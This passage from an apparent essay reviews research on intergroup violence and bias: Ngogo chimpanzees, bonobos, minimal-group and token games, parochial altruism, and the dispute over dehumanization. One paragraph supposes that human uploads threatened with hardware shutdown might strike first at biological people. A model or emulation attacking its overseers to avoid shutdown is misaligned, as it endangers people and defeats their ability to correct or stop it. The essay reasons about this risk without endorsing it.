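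Headlines about a chimpanzee "civil war" obscure this difference. Llorente warns that human war involves ideologies, symbolic identities and shared political aims that chimpanzees do not have in the same way. Sandel said in his university's announcement, "I would caution against anyone calling this a civil war", but he told Scientific American that Ngogo was the first place where one could definitively say that a civil war was happening. The phrase is fair if it only means that members of one community turned on each other. It is misleading when people treat the chimpanzees as evidence about the causes of human civil wars, because using the same term for both already assumes that they are alike.

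### The other close relative

Bonobos live south of the Congo River and look much like chimpanzees, but their communities often get along. *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos* (Samuni and Surbeck, 2023) is a study of two neighbouring groups at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Science News' *Bonobos, like humans, cooperate with unrelated members of other groups* reports that the groups met nearly 100 times over two years and spent 20% of the time together. Of more than 3,700 instances of grooming, 10% were between members of different groups, as was 6% of food sharing. Bonobos who shared food with a partner in the other group got something back only 14% of the time. The study covered two groups at one site, though, and other bonobos mix with their neighbours more or less often.

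Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, followed 12 male bonobos at Kokolopori and 14 male chimpanzees at Gombe for more than 9,000 hours in total. The bonobos were involved in aggression 2.8 times as often as the chimpanzees, but other males joined in only 1% of the male bonobos' attacks, compared with 13% of the male chimpanzees'. Mouginot and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may fight less often because fighting is riskier for them. A chimpanzee's opponent can call on allies, and a male who falls out with his own side weakens its defence against neighbours.

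That difference in frequency may not hold for the species as a whole. Another comparison in the wild found more physical aggression among male chimpanzees. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) studied 189 apes in 22 zoo groups and found no overall difference between the species, but large differences between groups of the same species. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than females, while female bonobos attacked males more than female chimpanzees did. Live Science's *A forest with bonobos has never been so quiet* describes an attack in February 2025 in which female bonobos attacked a male of their own community for about 30 minutes. The researchers suspect that he had tried to harm an infant.

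Bonobos have also now caused a death during a meeting between groups. Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues (2026), in *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos*, describe how four females and a male from one Kokolopori group attacked Rose, a female from the other, in August 2024. Soon afterwards, a young bonobo from the attackers' group was carrying Rose's 52-day-old daughter. The carrier's adolescent brother took the infant, dropped her and dragged her along the ground. Their mother then took her, carried her carefully and held her to the nipple, but the infant died the next day. The mother carried the body for two more days. Gareta García and colleagues think the death was probably unintended, because nobody saw the attackers target the infant and the adult who ended up with her tried to keep her alive. The incident is very different from the killings at Ngogo, but it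 shows that bonobos can band together against an outsider with fatal results.

A bonobo can be quarrelsome within its own group and tolerant towards its neighbours, while male chimpanzees may cooperate closely to kill outsiders. If people are at all similar, a mild temper in everyday life is poor evidence of how someone would treat an enemy group.

### From apes to people

Chimpanzees and bonobos are equally closely related to us, because they separated from each other long after the human line had split off. If both regularly killed their neighbours, the simplest explanation would be that our common ancestor did too and that we inherited the tendency. Because they differ in this behaviour, at least one of them must have changed, and comparing them does not show which.

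The common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos may have resembled chimpanzees, and bonobos may have become more tolerant in forests where food was more evenly spread and females could band together against aggressive males. Or the ancestor may have been tolerant, and chimpanzees and humans may have separately begun killing their neighbours. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* gives estimates of 69 to 287 deaths per 100,000 a year from fights between chimpanzee communities, which is comparable to the rates in small-scale human societies. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees*, a report from Tanzania, points out that we cannot know whether humans and chimpanzees inherited this similarity or arrived at it independently.

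Defenders of uploading might hope that group hatred is nearly all learned, so that engineers could avoid it by copying someone who grew up without it. The split at Ngogo bears on this hope because it shows that chimpanzees, which are closely related to us, can kill along group lines without being taught any doctrine about their enemies. Defenders therefore need evidence about people to support their view. Chimpanzees can't show that the view is false, because bonobos are just as closely related to us and mostly tolerate their neighbours. The Ngogo group may also have grown too large to hold together, whereas human towns of 200,000 strangers do not usually break up into warring halves.

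Whether people are similarly ready to turn on companions is a question for studies of people. If they are, a long record of peaceful behaviour would not show that a particular person, or a population of uploads, lacked that readiness. The Western males had such a record, and in 2010 they still appeared friendly with the Central males.

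## Minimal groups and token games: favouring one's own and harming others

People can turn on companions too. In classic experiments, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif let boys at holiday camps make friends, then put the friends into opposing groups and had the groups compete. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, remark on how easily this ended the friendships. But Sherif had given the boys something to fight over, since only one group could win. The Ngogo chimpanzees also had something to fight over, so neither case shows what a division into groups does by itself.

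Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, ran experiments on group bias around 1970. According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, he began with 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from one school, who came in groups of eight and already knew one another. Tajfel was a Polish Jew who had lost many relatives and friends between 1939 and 1945. Age of the Sage quotes his collaborator Michael Billig as saying later that the question behind the work was "How is genocide possible?"

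### Eight points against three

The experimenters projected clusters of dots onto a screen and asked each boy to guess the number. They then told him privately that he was an overestimator or an underestimator. In another experiment, boys chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky and learned that they belonged to the Klee group or the Kandinsky group. FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect* explains that the experimenters actually assigned the boys at random, and that no boy knew which group the others were in. Psychologists call these minimal groups because they lack almost everything that normally makes a group. The members never meet as a group, share no history and have no quarrel with the other side.

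Each boy then divided money between two other boys, whom he knew only by a number and a group label, by choosing one box from a printed table. In the video journal JoVE's protocol for repeating the study, a table has 14 boxes, each showing how many points each recipient gets. In the original experiments, a point was worth a tenth of a penny.

When both recipients belonged to the same group, whether his own or the other, a boy usually gave them about the same. When there was one from each group, he favoured his own. The online textbook publisher Lumen Learning gives the example of a boy who awards 8 points to the member of his own group and 3 to the outsider, although the same table offers 13 points to each. His choice puts his own group's member five points ahead of the outsider, but it leaves that member with five points fewer than the equal option and lowers the total from 26 to 11.

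Tajfel, Billig and colleagues reported in 1971 that boys dividing money between two groups generally favoured their own. The size of the joint total had no significant effect on their choices. They tried to get as much as possible for their own group, but the clearest influence was how far their group came out ahead of the other, even when a bigger lead left it with less money.

The sums were tiny. An outsider who received 3 points instead of 13 got one penny less but still received something, so it is hard to say whether the boy who chose that box meant to harm him or only to make his own side look better. Every table also listed both recipients, so the boys could not help one side without comparing it with the other.

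Not everybody discriminates in these experiments. *Predicting intergroup fairness and ingroup bias in the minimal group paradigm* found that prosocial people, who tend to care about what others receive, preferred fair divisions, while competitive people, who like to come out ahead, preferred biased ones. Participants in general still thought more highly of their own group. So a person can prefer her own group without any evidence that it is better and still give both groups the same amount.

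### Do people expect favours back?

Tajfel and Turner argued that people want to think well of the groups they belong to, and so want those groups to come out ahead of others. The main rival explanation is that people expect favours back from their own group. Each boy in Tajfel's experiments gave out money and also received whatever the others gave him. If he assumed that members of the Klee group would look after one another, he had a reason to do his share, even though the boys he helped would not know it was him. Psychologists call this idea bounded generalized reciprocity. Any member of the group may return a favour, not just the person who received it, but people do not expect the same from outsiders.

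That does not seem to be the whole explanation, because people can favour their own group even when nobody can repay them. *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy* (Houf and Schwieren, 2026) tested this with 376 students at two German universities. Each student rolled a die 60 times in private, and a rule stated how to allocate tokens between groups after each roll. Nobody could check the rolls, so students could break the rule to help a group without risking punishment or hoping for thanks. They still favoured their own group, at the out-group's expense.

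These groups weren't quite minimal, because members attended the same university and had earned a reward together in a short picture-guessing task. Some students also faced a middle group that had only some things in common with them. If it shared both their university and their taste in painters, they neither helped nor cheated it, but only after going through the instructions a second time. If it shared just one of the two, they treated it no better than the out-group.

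Older evidence is mixed. The experimenters who compared prosocial and competitive people also varied "fate control", how far one side decides what the other receives, and found no significant change in how people divided the money. *Power and Status in Majority-Minority Relations*, a thesis that used Tajfel's tables, reports that discrimination disappeared when group members had little or no power. This could be because powerless people have nothing to offer in exchange for favours, or equally because favouring your own side feels pointless when your choice hardly counts.

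Favouritism therefore does not require expecting something back, though that expectation may strengthen it. A weaker form of the rival explanation could still be true. People whose friends, colleagues and relatives have repaid them all their lives might go on favouring their own group out of habit, even when they roll a die alone.

### Helping without harming

To tell a wish to help one's own side from a wish to hurt the other, experimenters need to let people do one without the other. Psychologists published a game in 2008 that does this, with the unwieldy name of the intergroup prisoner's dilemma–maximizing difference game. Two groups of three people play against each other, and each player has some tokens to keep or give away. Suppose that one token has these effects:

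| What the player does with the token | The player gets | Each of her two teammates gets | Each of three rivals gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps her group | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Helps her group and harms the rivals | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A player who pays to help her own group can also harm the rival group at no extra cost, but the harm does her own group no good. The only reason to choose it over help alone is that she wants the rivals to have less, or thinks they are about to harm her.

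A formula from Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, makes the choice exact. They describe a person's preferences as

u = x + αxᵢ + γxₒ

where x is the person's own payoff, xᵢ is the payoff of a member of her own group and xₒ is the payoff of an outsider. The weight α measures how much she cares about her own group's members, and γ measures how much she cares about outsiders. If γ is smaller than α, she favours her own group. If γ is below zero, she would like outsiders to be worse off, which Böhm and colleagues call outgroup hate. In-group bias and out-group hostility are therefore different things in this formula, since somebody with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.1 is biased but wishes outsiders mildly well.

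With everyone in the game weighted this way, keeping a token is worth 2 to the player, helping is worth 1 + 2α, and helping while harming is worth 1 + 2α − 3γ. The person with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.1 values these choices at 2, 2.2 and 1.9, so she helps her group without harming the rivals. If her γ were −0.1, the harmful option would be worth 2.5 and she would choose it. For any value of α, harming beats plain helping only if γ is negative.

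In an older version of the game, a player can only keep the token or use it to both help her group and harm the rivals. With α = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the harmful option is worth 2.3 to her, more than the 2 she gets from keeping the token, so she harms the rivals even though she wishes them well. Experimenters who used only this version could easily have mistaken loyalty to one's own group for hatred of the rivals.

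In the first experiment with the newer game, players who gave tokens away put almost all of them in the harmless pool. In a later experiment, groups played repeatedly, half after a period of peaceful play and half after a period of sharper conflict. Giving players a harmless way to help their side significantly reduced the conflict between groups.

### Striking first

Strangers in a laboratory have no reason to hate each other, so it also matters how people behave in groups they care about. In *Parochial reciprocity*, Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues (2023) ran an online experiment with 973 members of real-life groups. Players could pay to benefit their own group, and could choose to harm the other group as well at no extra cost. The researchers varied whether the other group posed a threat, and asked players what they expected members of both groups to do.

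People who valued their own group more were no more likely to harm the other group. People who expected the other group to attack did harm it pre-emptively, but only when that group really was a threat.

This is a more reassuring picture than one in which love of one's own group brings hatred of others. But people who attack first out of fear can do as much damage as people who attack out of hatred. If both sides expect an attack, both will attack, even if nobody wanted to hurt anyone, and each attack will seem to confirm the other side's fears.

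### Measuring generosity and bias separately

In simulations of war among early foragers, one gene makes people altruistic and a separate one makes them parochial. Böhm and colleagues wanted to know whether the two traits are also separate in real people. Earlier researchers had mostly compared how much people gave to insiders with how much they gave to outsiders. That method makes selfish people look unbiased, because they give nothing to either group.

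Böhm and colleagues used two sets of six choices. In the first, which measures altruism, a participant divides money between herself and an unknown member of her own group. In the second, which measures parochialism, she divides money between a member of her own group and a member of another group. She gets nothing herself, so selfishness can't mask her preference between the groups.

The five studies had 1,121 participants in total. When 156 German students took the test twice, two weeks apart, their altruism scores correlated at 0.66 and their parochialism scores at 0.58, where 1 would mean that everybody kept the same rank. People's parochialism is therefore fairly stable, at least over two weeks.

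The five studies produced 2,156 pairs of scores, as many participants provided more than one. In 43% of the pairs, the person was generous and treated the two groups alike, and in 8% the person was self-interested but still treated them alike. In another 43%, the person was weakly parochial, putting their own group's payoff first. Two-thirds of these were self-interested and one-third generous. The remaining 6% covered every other combination, including all the strongly parochial. Favouring one's own side was therefore very common in these samples, but few people would make their own side poorer in order to hurt outsiders.

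In the German and American samples, generous people also tended to be fairer to outsiders. The correlation was about 0.5, so the two traits overlap but are distinct. Only 14% of the score pairs came from people who were generous and weakly parochial. This was the closest common match to the simulation's parochial altruist, though a mild version of it. Among 111 Nyangatom people in Ethiopia, the two scores were unrelated.

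Böhm and colleagues had 193 supporters of Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, German football clubs with a fierce rivalry, play the older game, in which helping one's own side always harms the other. Fans who were more altruistic towards their own side gave more, as did those who were more parochial. The pattern was the same when 425 American Democrats and Republicans played the newer game. However, the statistical model that included the two traits explained only 4% of the variation in harmful giving, compared with 21% in harmless giving.

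This partly conflicts with Columbus and colleagues, who found that people who cared more about their group were no more likely to harm outsiders. Isabel Thielmann and Robert Böhm worked on both papers, so the disagreement isn't between rival research groups. It may come from differences in the groups and in how the researchers measured preferences. But the effect is small, at 4%, so something other than these two traits mostly explains why some Democrats and Republicans paid to harm the other party.

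### The same person against different rivals

The simulation also predicts that people who live with conflict will become both more altruistic and more parochial. The Nyangatom regularly fight neighbouring peoples across the borders with Kenya and South Sudan, and most have experienced the conflict directly, for example by having a relative killed or injured. Böhm and colleagues compared 61 Nyangatom who lived near hostile groups with 50 who lived several days' walk away. In the previous six months, 54% of the border group and 16% of the others had taken part in violent conflict. The border group was more altruistic towards other Nyangatom, but no more parochial towards the enemy group that the researchers asked about.

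One reason may be that 100 of the 111 fell into the weakly parochial class, which left little room for a difference. People far from the border may have thought about the enemy in much the same way as people near it. Strikingly few were strongly parochial towards people who had been killing their relatives, although dividing a little money with an unknown member of the other side is very different from taking part in a raid.

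The fifth study asked 236 Americans about five pairs of groups: men and women, meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters, Republicans and Democrats, Christians and Muslims, and supporters of the pro-life and pro-choice movements. Each person took the test for the pair they thought most in conflict and the pair they thought least in conflict. People were more parochial where they saw more conflict, but their altruism towards their own side hardly changed.

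Böhm and colleagues had not expected parochialism to vary with the rival group, and they point out that the original model does not allow for it. The same person can be fair to vegetarians and unfair to Republicans within fifteen minutes. The difference between high-conflict and low-conflict pairs was small, about a seventh of the typical spread between scores. Because people chose their own pairs, the study can't show that conflict caused the bias. But it is evidence against treating parochialism as a single quantity that a person has more or less of.

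### Nasty neighbours

When people compete for each other's money, they can treat their own group more harshly. Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024), in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, had 12,863 people in 51 countries play a contest between an attacker and a defender. Each starts with 10 units, worth ten minutes of the average wage in their country, and secretly decides how many to spend. Both lose whatever they spend. If the attacker spends more, the attacker takes everything the defender has left. Otherwise the defender keeps it.

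Suppose the attacker spends 4 and the defender spends 3. The attacker finishes with 13, his remaining 6 plus the defender's 7, and the defender finishes with nothing. If the defender had spent 4, both would have finished with 6. Neither player can safely settle on one amount, because an attacker who knew that the defender always spent 3 would always spend 4, and a defender who knew that would spend 4 as well. If neither spends anything, they keep all 20 units between them, so any spending reduces their combined total.

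Each participant played against one person from their own country, 25 from other countries and one whose country they did not know. Romano and colleagues had predicted that people would compete less hard against their compatriots. The opposite happened in all 51 countries. People spent about 0.35 units more attacking compatriots than attacking others, and 0.28 more defending against them. They also spent more against people from nearby and culturally similar countries than against those from distant ones.

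The difference of a third of a unit out of ten is small, but it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if people were simply more aggressive towards outsiders. Romano and colleagues found the same in Britain. In Kenya, where 552 people from four ethnic groups played, the effect was clear only for defence. It did not depend on whether the two groups had a violent history, like the Luo and the Kikuyu, or a more peaceful one.

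People who attack their compatriots often favour them in other situations. In a further British study, 400 people also played a trust game, in which one player sends money that triples on the way and the other decides how much to return. Participants sent and returned more money to fellow citizens, but also spent more on attacking them in the contest. How much a person favoured compatriots in the trust game did not predict how hard that person fought them.

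The effect may arise because people see their own group as the place where they compete. It was stronger among participants who felt they competed with compatriots for scarce resources. In an experiment with artificial groups, people could pay to reduce others' earnings. When the target earned less, they attacked members of their own group more harshly than outsiders. When the target earned more, they attacked outsiders more harshly. This pattern would fit people who worry about being overtaken within their own group and about outsiders who are already ahead.

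Romano and colleagues also reanalysed a study of 18,411 people in 42 societies. On average, participants cooperated more with compatriots than with others, but only 48% of individuals did so. Another 32% cooperated more with foreigners and strangers, and 20% made no distinction. Some of the 32% may have chosen erratically, since inconsistent choices can favour one group by chance.

Nationality is a weak bond between strangers on the internet, and Romano and colleagues caution against extending the result to families, friends or small communities. The effect also did not appear when people could choose whether to compete with a member of their own political side or the other. The contest shows that fierce competition need not come from group hatred, but it does not establish that people are kinder to foreigners.

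### Who seems to need it

In *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* (2025), anthropologists Cody Ross and Anne Pisor studied real neighbours rather than anonymous players. They worked in two small communities in Colombia, one on the coast and one inland, where Afrocolombians live alongside Indigenous Emberá people. The 230 participants were each shown photographs of all the adults in their community and played three games with coins. Across the three games, the stakes averaged about 35 US dollars a person.

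In the giving game, players could keep coins or place them on photographs. In the taking game, a coin already lay on every photograph and players could pocket it. The taker gains exactly what the other person loses, so selfishness is enough to explain taking. In the reduction game, a player could pay 1,000 pesos to take 4,000 pesos from someone else. By the formula above, a player who cares only about payoffs would do that only if she put a weight below −0.25 on the other person's income.

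Few people paid to make a neighbour poorer. Average spending on this was 16% of the stake on the coast and 9% inland, and at least half of the players in each place spent nothing. Many were willing to take from their neighbours for their own gain, and players took about 31% of the coins on the coast and 52% inland.

In both communities, Afrocolombians and Emberá gave more to their own group. In the taking game, inland Afrocolombians left more coins for other Afrocolombians, but those on the coast left more for the Emberá, or showed no preference once Ross and Pisor adjusted for factors such as kinship and wealth.

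Ross and Pisor think the difference lies in who seems to need help. The coastal Emberá live beside a landfill, and everyone knows they are poor. The inland Emberá in the study are poor too, but a more prosperous Emberá community lives on a reserve nearby, and inland Afrocolombians tend to assume that all Emberá are well off. In fact, Afrocolombian households have about 3.7 times the wealth of Emberá households in both places. If Ross and Pisor are right, a mistaken belief about wealth caused behaviour that an observer would probably have attributed to ethnic prejudice.

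The comparison can't rule out other causes. The inland community also lies on an ethnic boundary, where groups of more equal size have more reason to see each other as rivals, and two communities are too few to separate these effects. Ross and Pisor base their explanation partly on interviews and months of living there. It is plausible, but testing it properly would require changing people's beliefs about their neighbours' wealth or studying many more communities.

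Need can also make people more parochial. *Do crises increase parochial behavior?* (Jaimovich, Smith and Xu, 2026) examines donations in England during the Covid pandemic. Donations to local charities grew over 50% more than donations to charities that worked more widely. In areas with many deaths, donors gave more locally and responded less to appeals for disasters abroad. The shift largely reversed after the first year, when deaths fell, which suggests that people's underlying preferences had not changed.

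Jaimovich and colleagues offer a simple model of how this can happen. Suppose a donor weights local causes 1.2 times as heavily as distant ones. Under one plausible setting of the model, she gives 1.44 times as much to the local charity as to a distant one in normal times. If need then rises equally everywhere, the ratio can rise to 1.73, even though her weights haven't changed. A crisis that affects everybody can therefore make an existing bias show more strongly. Giving more to the local food bank is fairly harmless, but Jaimovich and colleagues also cite research that found a rise in hate crimes against members of East Asian communities during the pandemic.

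Pisor and Ross (2023) review the wider research in *Parochial altruism* and conclude that favouritism paired with hostility varies greatly between individuals, situations and groups, and that researchers' expectations and methods affect how much of it they find. In the token games, for example, the same players look more hostile when researchers remove the harmless option.

### Readiness and triggers

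The evidence for favouring one's own is strong and the bias is easy to trigger, so most people probably have a disposition to do it. Tajfel and colleagues were more cautious, and discussed their results partly in terms of a general norm in some societies about how to treat outsiders. By 14, a Bristol schoolboy has spent years in teams and school houses, and may have learned from them to stick up for his side. A copy of him as an adult would favour his own side whether the bias came from a disposition or a learned norm.

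Out-group hostility depends much more on the situation. The evidence that threat increases it is strongest, and the evidence for need is reasonable. The evidence for a history of conflict is weaker than one might expect, since past violence between Kenyan groups made no difference in the contest. What people have learned also matters, because they use it to judge which groups are rivals, how dangerous they are and whether they are rich. These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of bodily state.

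A faithful emulation would therefore probably favour its own group, and might never become hostile if nobody threatened it. But if biological people could switch off the uploads' hardware, the uploads would face a real threat from the start. The evidence from Columbus and colleagues suggests they could then strike first without hating anyone.

Choosing the right person to copy could help, since about half of the scores Böhm and colleagues collected came from people who treated both groups alike. A test like theirs might identify such people if those taking it didn't know its purpose. But it would have to involve the relevant groups, because someone who divides money evenly between engineering and business students might still divide power unevenly between uploads and everyone else.

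## The Ascent of Man scale and the dispute over dehumanization

Few players in the token games would pay to make a stranger poorer, yet ordinary people have taken part in massacres. One common explanation is dehumanization, regarding some people as less than fully human. On this view, killers who think of their victims as vermin lose the reluctance that normally stops people from hurting each other. A Rwandan radio station called Tutsis cockroaches before the 1994 genocide, and Nazi propaganda depicted Jews as pests.

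If the dehumanization explanation is right, kindness is a weaker safeguard than it looks. A faithful emulation of a kind woman would be as kind as she is, but perhaps only to those she counts as people.

In recent decades psychologists mostly studied mild forms of dehumanization and measured them indirectly. In one approach, they ask participants which emotions a group feels. People tend to say that outsiders feel fear and excitement, which animals also feel, but to attribute more of the emotions they consider uniquely human, such as compassion and embarrassment, to their own group. Psychologists call this infrahumanization. Researchers generally assumed that few people would say openly that another group was less human.

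### Placing groups on a slider

Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015), in *The Ascent of Man*, tested that assumption by asking people directly. Participants see the familiar drawing of human evolution, with five silhouettes running from an ape-like ancestor on all fours to an upright modern human. Below it is a list of groups, each with a slider. The instructions explain that some people "seem highly evolved whereas others seem no different than lower animals", and ask how evolved the average member of each group is. Each slider gives a rating from 0 to 100. The measure of dehumanization is the participant's rating of their own group minus their rating of another group. Later researchers renamed this the Ascent of Humans scale and used it for other groups, including obese Americans in *Blatant Dehumanization of People with Obesity*.

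In the first study, 172 Americans recruited online gave Americans an average rating of 91.5. They rated Europeans (91.9) and Japanese people (91.1) about the same, but gave lower ratings to Chinese people (88.4), South Koreans (86.9), Mexican immigrants (83.7), Arabs (80.9) and Muslims (77.6). Half of the participants rated Muslims at 91 or higher, while a quarter rated them at 60 or lower. The instructions could have encouraged people to rank groups, so Kteily and colleagues showed the scale without those instructions to 96 other Americans, who gave almost the same ratings.

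The gap was much wider in some other settings. *The enemy as animal* (Bruneau and Kteily, 2017) reports ratings on the scale by Israelis and Palestinians during the 2014 Gaza war. The table combines the Israeli ratings with five sets from Kteily and colleagues.

| Who rated whom | Average gap | Median gap | A quarter of raters gave a gap of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans rating Arabs, in a fairly calm period | 10.6 | 0 | 20 |
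| Americans rating Arabs, within about two weeks of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings | 15.6 | 0 | 25 |
| Britons rating Muslims, days after two Muslim converts murdered a soldier in London | 21.0 | 2.5 | 40.5 |
| Hungarians rating Roma | 29.0 | 20 | 50 |
| Americans rating members of the Islamic State (ISIS) | 37.0 | 29 | 72 |
| Israelis rating Palestinians | 39.8 | about 40 | 69 |

In the first two rows, at least half of the Americans rated Arabs level with their own group or above it. Israelis surveyed during the war typically rated Palestinians far below their own group. Their average rating of Palestinians was 41, closer to the ape-like end of the scale than to the modern human. Palestinians gave Israelis comparably low ratings, although Israelis were richer and far more powerful, so people don't reserve low ratings for groups they consider weak or poor.

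The numbers in different rows are only roughly comparable. Ratings of a group depend partly on which other groups are on the list, according to the full title of *Salience Matters*. Devin Johnson (2023) examined several concerns about the scale in a doctoral thesis at McMaster University but still encourages researchers to use it.

### What low ratings predicted

Kteily and colleagues tested whether the scale measured anything more than dislike. In most of their studies they measured dislike separately, for example by asking how warm or cold people felt towards a group, and checked whether the gap still predicted people's views when dislike was held constant.

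People who rated a group lower often supported treating it worse. Americans who rated Arabs lower wanted to give them fewer of a limited number of visas. They also reported less anger, guilt, shame and compassion after reading that police had taken away an Arab boy caught shoplifting but not the white friend caught with him. Hungarians who rated Roma lower gave more support to policies such as reducing the number of Roma teachers and making it harder for Roma to get social housing. All these links remained after controlling for dislike of the group.

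The evidence on support for torture and bombing is less consistent. In one American study, people who rated Arabs lower were more willing to torture suspects, or to bomb a whole country that harboured terrorists. That link was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers controlled for prejudice, but it remained reliable in the British study and in the study of attitudes to ISIS. In the ISIS study, people who gave ISIS members low ratings also preferred to spend money on policing Muslim communities in the United States rather than on schools and libraries there.

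After the Boston bombings, Kteily and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with a Twitter message calling for every Muslim to be wiped off the earth. Most rejected it, but people who rated Arabs further below Americans on the Ascent of Man scale tended to agree with it more. A gap one standard deviation wider (a typical amount by which people differ) went with about half a standard deviation more agreement.

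A single question about warmth is too crude to hold dislike fully constant, so the slider will pick up some of the dislike that the question misses. The scale could then appear to predict something beyond dislike when it was partly a second measure of dislike. This is less of a worry in the studies that measured prejudice with several questions, such as the British one.

None of these studies can show that low ratings cause support for violence. Ratings from around the time of the Boston bombings suggest that violence can also affect ratings. The average gap between ratings of Americans and Arabs was 10.8 two months before the attack, 15.6 soon after it and 10.1 six months later, in separate samples. Most of the increase came from people rating Americans higher, although those who believed that Islamic terrorists were responsible did rate Arabs lower.

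It is also unclear what people mean by a low rating. Kteily and colleagues compared the ratings of ISIS members with 17 descriptions of them. People who gave low ratings were especially likely to deny that ISIS members were mature, responsible or rational, and to call them backward and primitive. Low ratings were less strongly linked to seeing them as objects. So a low rating may mostly mean "uncivilized", and people can call a group uncivilized without doubting that its members are human.

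### Ten students in a scanner

People may hide their prejudices when asked about them, so Harris and Fiske (2006), in *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low*, looked for dehumanization in brain activity. They started from a theory that people judge groups by warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can act on their intentions), and that each combination goes with a particular emotion. Americans tend to feel pride about Olympic athletes, who seem warm and competent. They tend to envy the rich, who seem competent but cold, and pity the elderly, who seem warm but not competent. They tend to feel disgust towards homeless people and drug addicts, who seem to lack both qualities.

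Ten Princeton University students looked at 48 photographs of people from such groups while in a brain scanner, for six seconds each. After each photograph, they chose which of the four emotions they felt most. Harris and Fiske focused on the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is usually more active when people think about other people than when they think about things.

Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex rose clearly above its resting level when students saw the groups linked with pride, envy and pity. The rise for homeless people and addicts was too small to be statistically significant. Photographs of those two groups did activate the insula and the amygdala, in a pattern that fits disgust. Another 12 students looked at objects, including an overflowing toilet and a sports car. Their medial prefrontal cortex barely responded, apart from a small reaction to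 enviable objects, which Harris and Fiske attributed to students thinking of the owner.

The study found a weaker brain response to homeless people and addicts, which is much less than it is often cited as showing, that the brain fails to register homeless people as human. The response fell short of the threshold in a sample of ten people, but it was still there. In the part of the medial prefrontal cortex that responded to the other three kinds of group, its size was 0.30 on a standard measure, compared with 0.41 to 0.50 for the others. Even that comparison was biased toward the other groups, because Harris and Fiske picked out the area by its response to them. They found the weaker response again in a later study, *Social groups that elicit disgust are differentially processed in mPFC*, so it probably wasn't a fluke.

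The students could have shown the weaker response without believing that homeless people aren't human. A student who sees a homeless man for six seconds may avoid thinking about his life because it is upsetting, or because she has learned to look away from people on the street. Either would reduce activity in an area that people use to think about other minds. The students only looked at photographs, so the study didn't test whether the weaker response leads anyone to do harm. Harris and Fiske wrote that such evidence could begin to help explain atrocities if other researchers replicated and extended it.

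*Denying humanity*, a later brain-scanning study of the slider by Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues, had participants judge ten groups, including Europeans, Muslims and rats. They judged how evolved the groups were, how much they themselves disliked each group, how different it seemed and how alike its members were. Brain activity differed between the judgement of how evolved the groups were and the other three, which supports the claim that the scale measures something other than dislike. But different questions might well produce different brain activity, whatever people believe about the groups' humanity.

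### Cockroaches cannot betray anyone

In *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2020), the psychologist Harriet Over questions the explanation as a whole. She takes it to claim that people see members of an out-group as less than human, and that this makes the out-group easier to harm. She argues that even in the standard examples of extreme dehumanization, perpetrators do not treat their victims as they would treat nonhuman things. They may deny the victims some human qualities, but they credit them with others.

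Many of those other qualities are vices. Nazi propaganda compared Jews to rats but also accused them of conspiring to dominate the world. A rat can spread disease, but it cannot plot, lie or betray its country. Someone who hates a group for its supposed treachery must think its members make plans, understand loyalty and choose to be disloyal.

In Vienna in 1938, Nazis and their supporters forced Jews to scrub the streets while crowds watched and jeered. This humiliated the victims because they had a standing among their neighbours to lose, and the crowd knew it. Such cruelty seems to depend on the perpetrator seeing the victim as a person who can feel shame, rather than as vermin.

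The philosopher Kate Manne made a related objection in 2016. According to The Hedgehog Review's *Who Do We Think We Are?* (2021), she thinks dehumanization theory overstates how much recognizing people as human inclines us to treat them decently. She might be right, since people can be merciless to rivals, traitors and unfaithful spouses, who are all human. Comparing someone to an animal doesn't necessarily lead to cruelty either, as many people are devoted to their dogs.

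The indirect measures face a similar problem. If the list of "human" emotions is mostly pleasant, people who merely prefer their own group will attribute more of them to it and so seem to dehumanize outsiders. *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* examines this possibility. A fair test must include unpleasant emotions that only humans have, such as bitterness and contempt. People who merely dislike a group should attribute more of these to it, whereas people who deny its humanity should attribute fewer. Defenders of infrahumanization theory cite studies in which people attributed more of both pleasant and unpleasant human emotions to their own group, which simple preference would not predict.

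Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, reply that Over attacks a straw man and ignores much of the research. They argue that people can see a group as lacking humanness to some degree without placing it outside the species. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, also think that she exaggerates the claims she attacks, but they find her positive suggestions useful. They propose that "human" is a category with better and worse examples. Most people consider a penguin a bird but a less typical one than a robin, and they could similarly regard members of a despised group as human but not very good examples of humans.

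This reply accounts for the treacherous enemy, since a group can be cunning and still seem to lack warmth or self-control. But it weakens the original explanation, which was that killing becomes easy because moral rules protect humans and the victims no longer count as human. If killers still regard each victim as a human, just a poor example of one, that doesn't explain why the rules stop protecting them. Dehumanization then becomes one of many ways to think badly of people, and researchers have to show that it has effects that hatred, fear and contempt do not. Kteily and Landry's (2022) review, *Dehumanization*, considers these challenges and maintains that openly likening groups to animals has important implications for hostility between groups.

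### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

Part of the dispute may come from treating all violence as one thing. *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) reports five experiments that compared harm that benefits the perpetrator with harm the perpetrator thinks the victim deserves. Dehumanizing the victims made people more willing to harm them for gain, but not as punishment.

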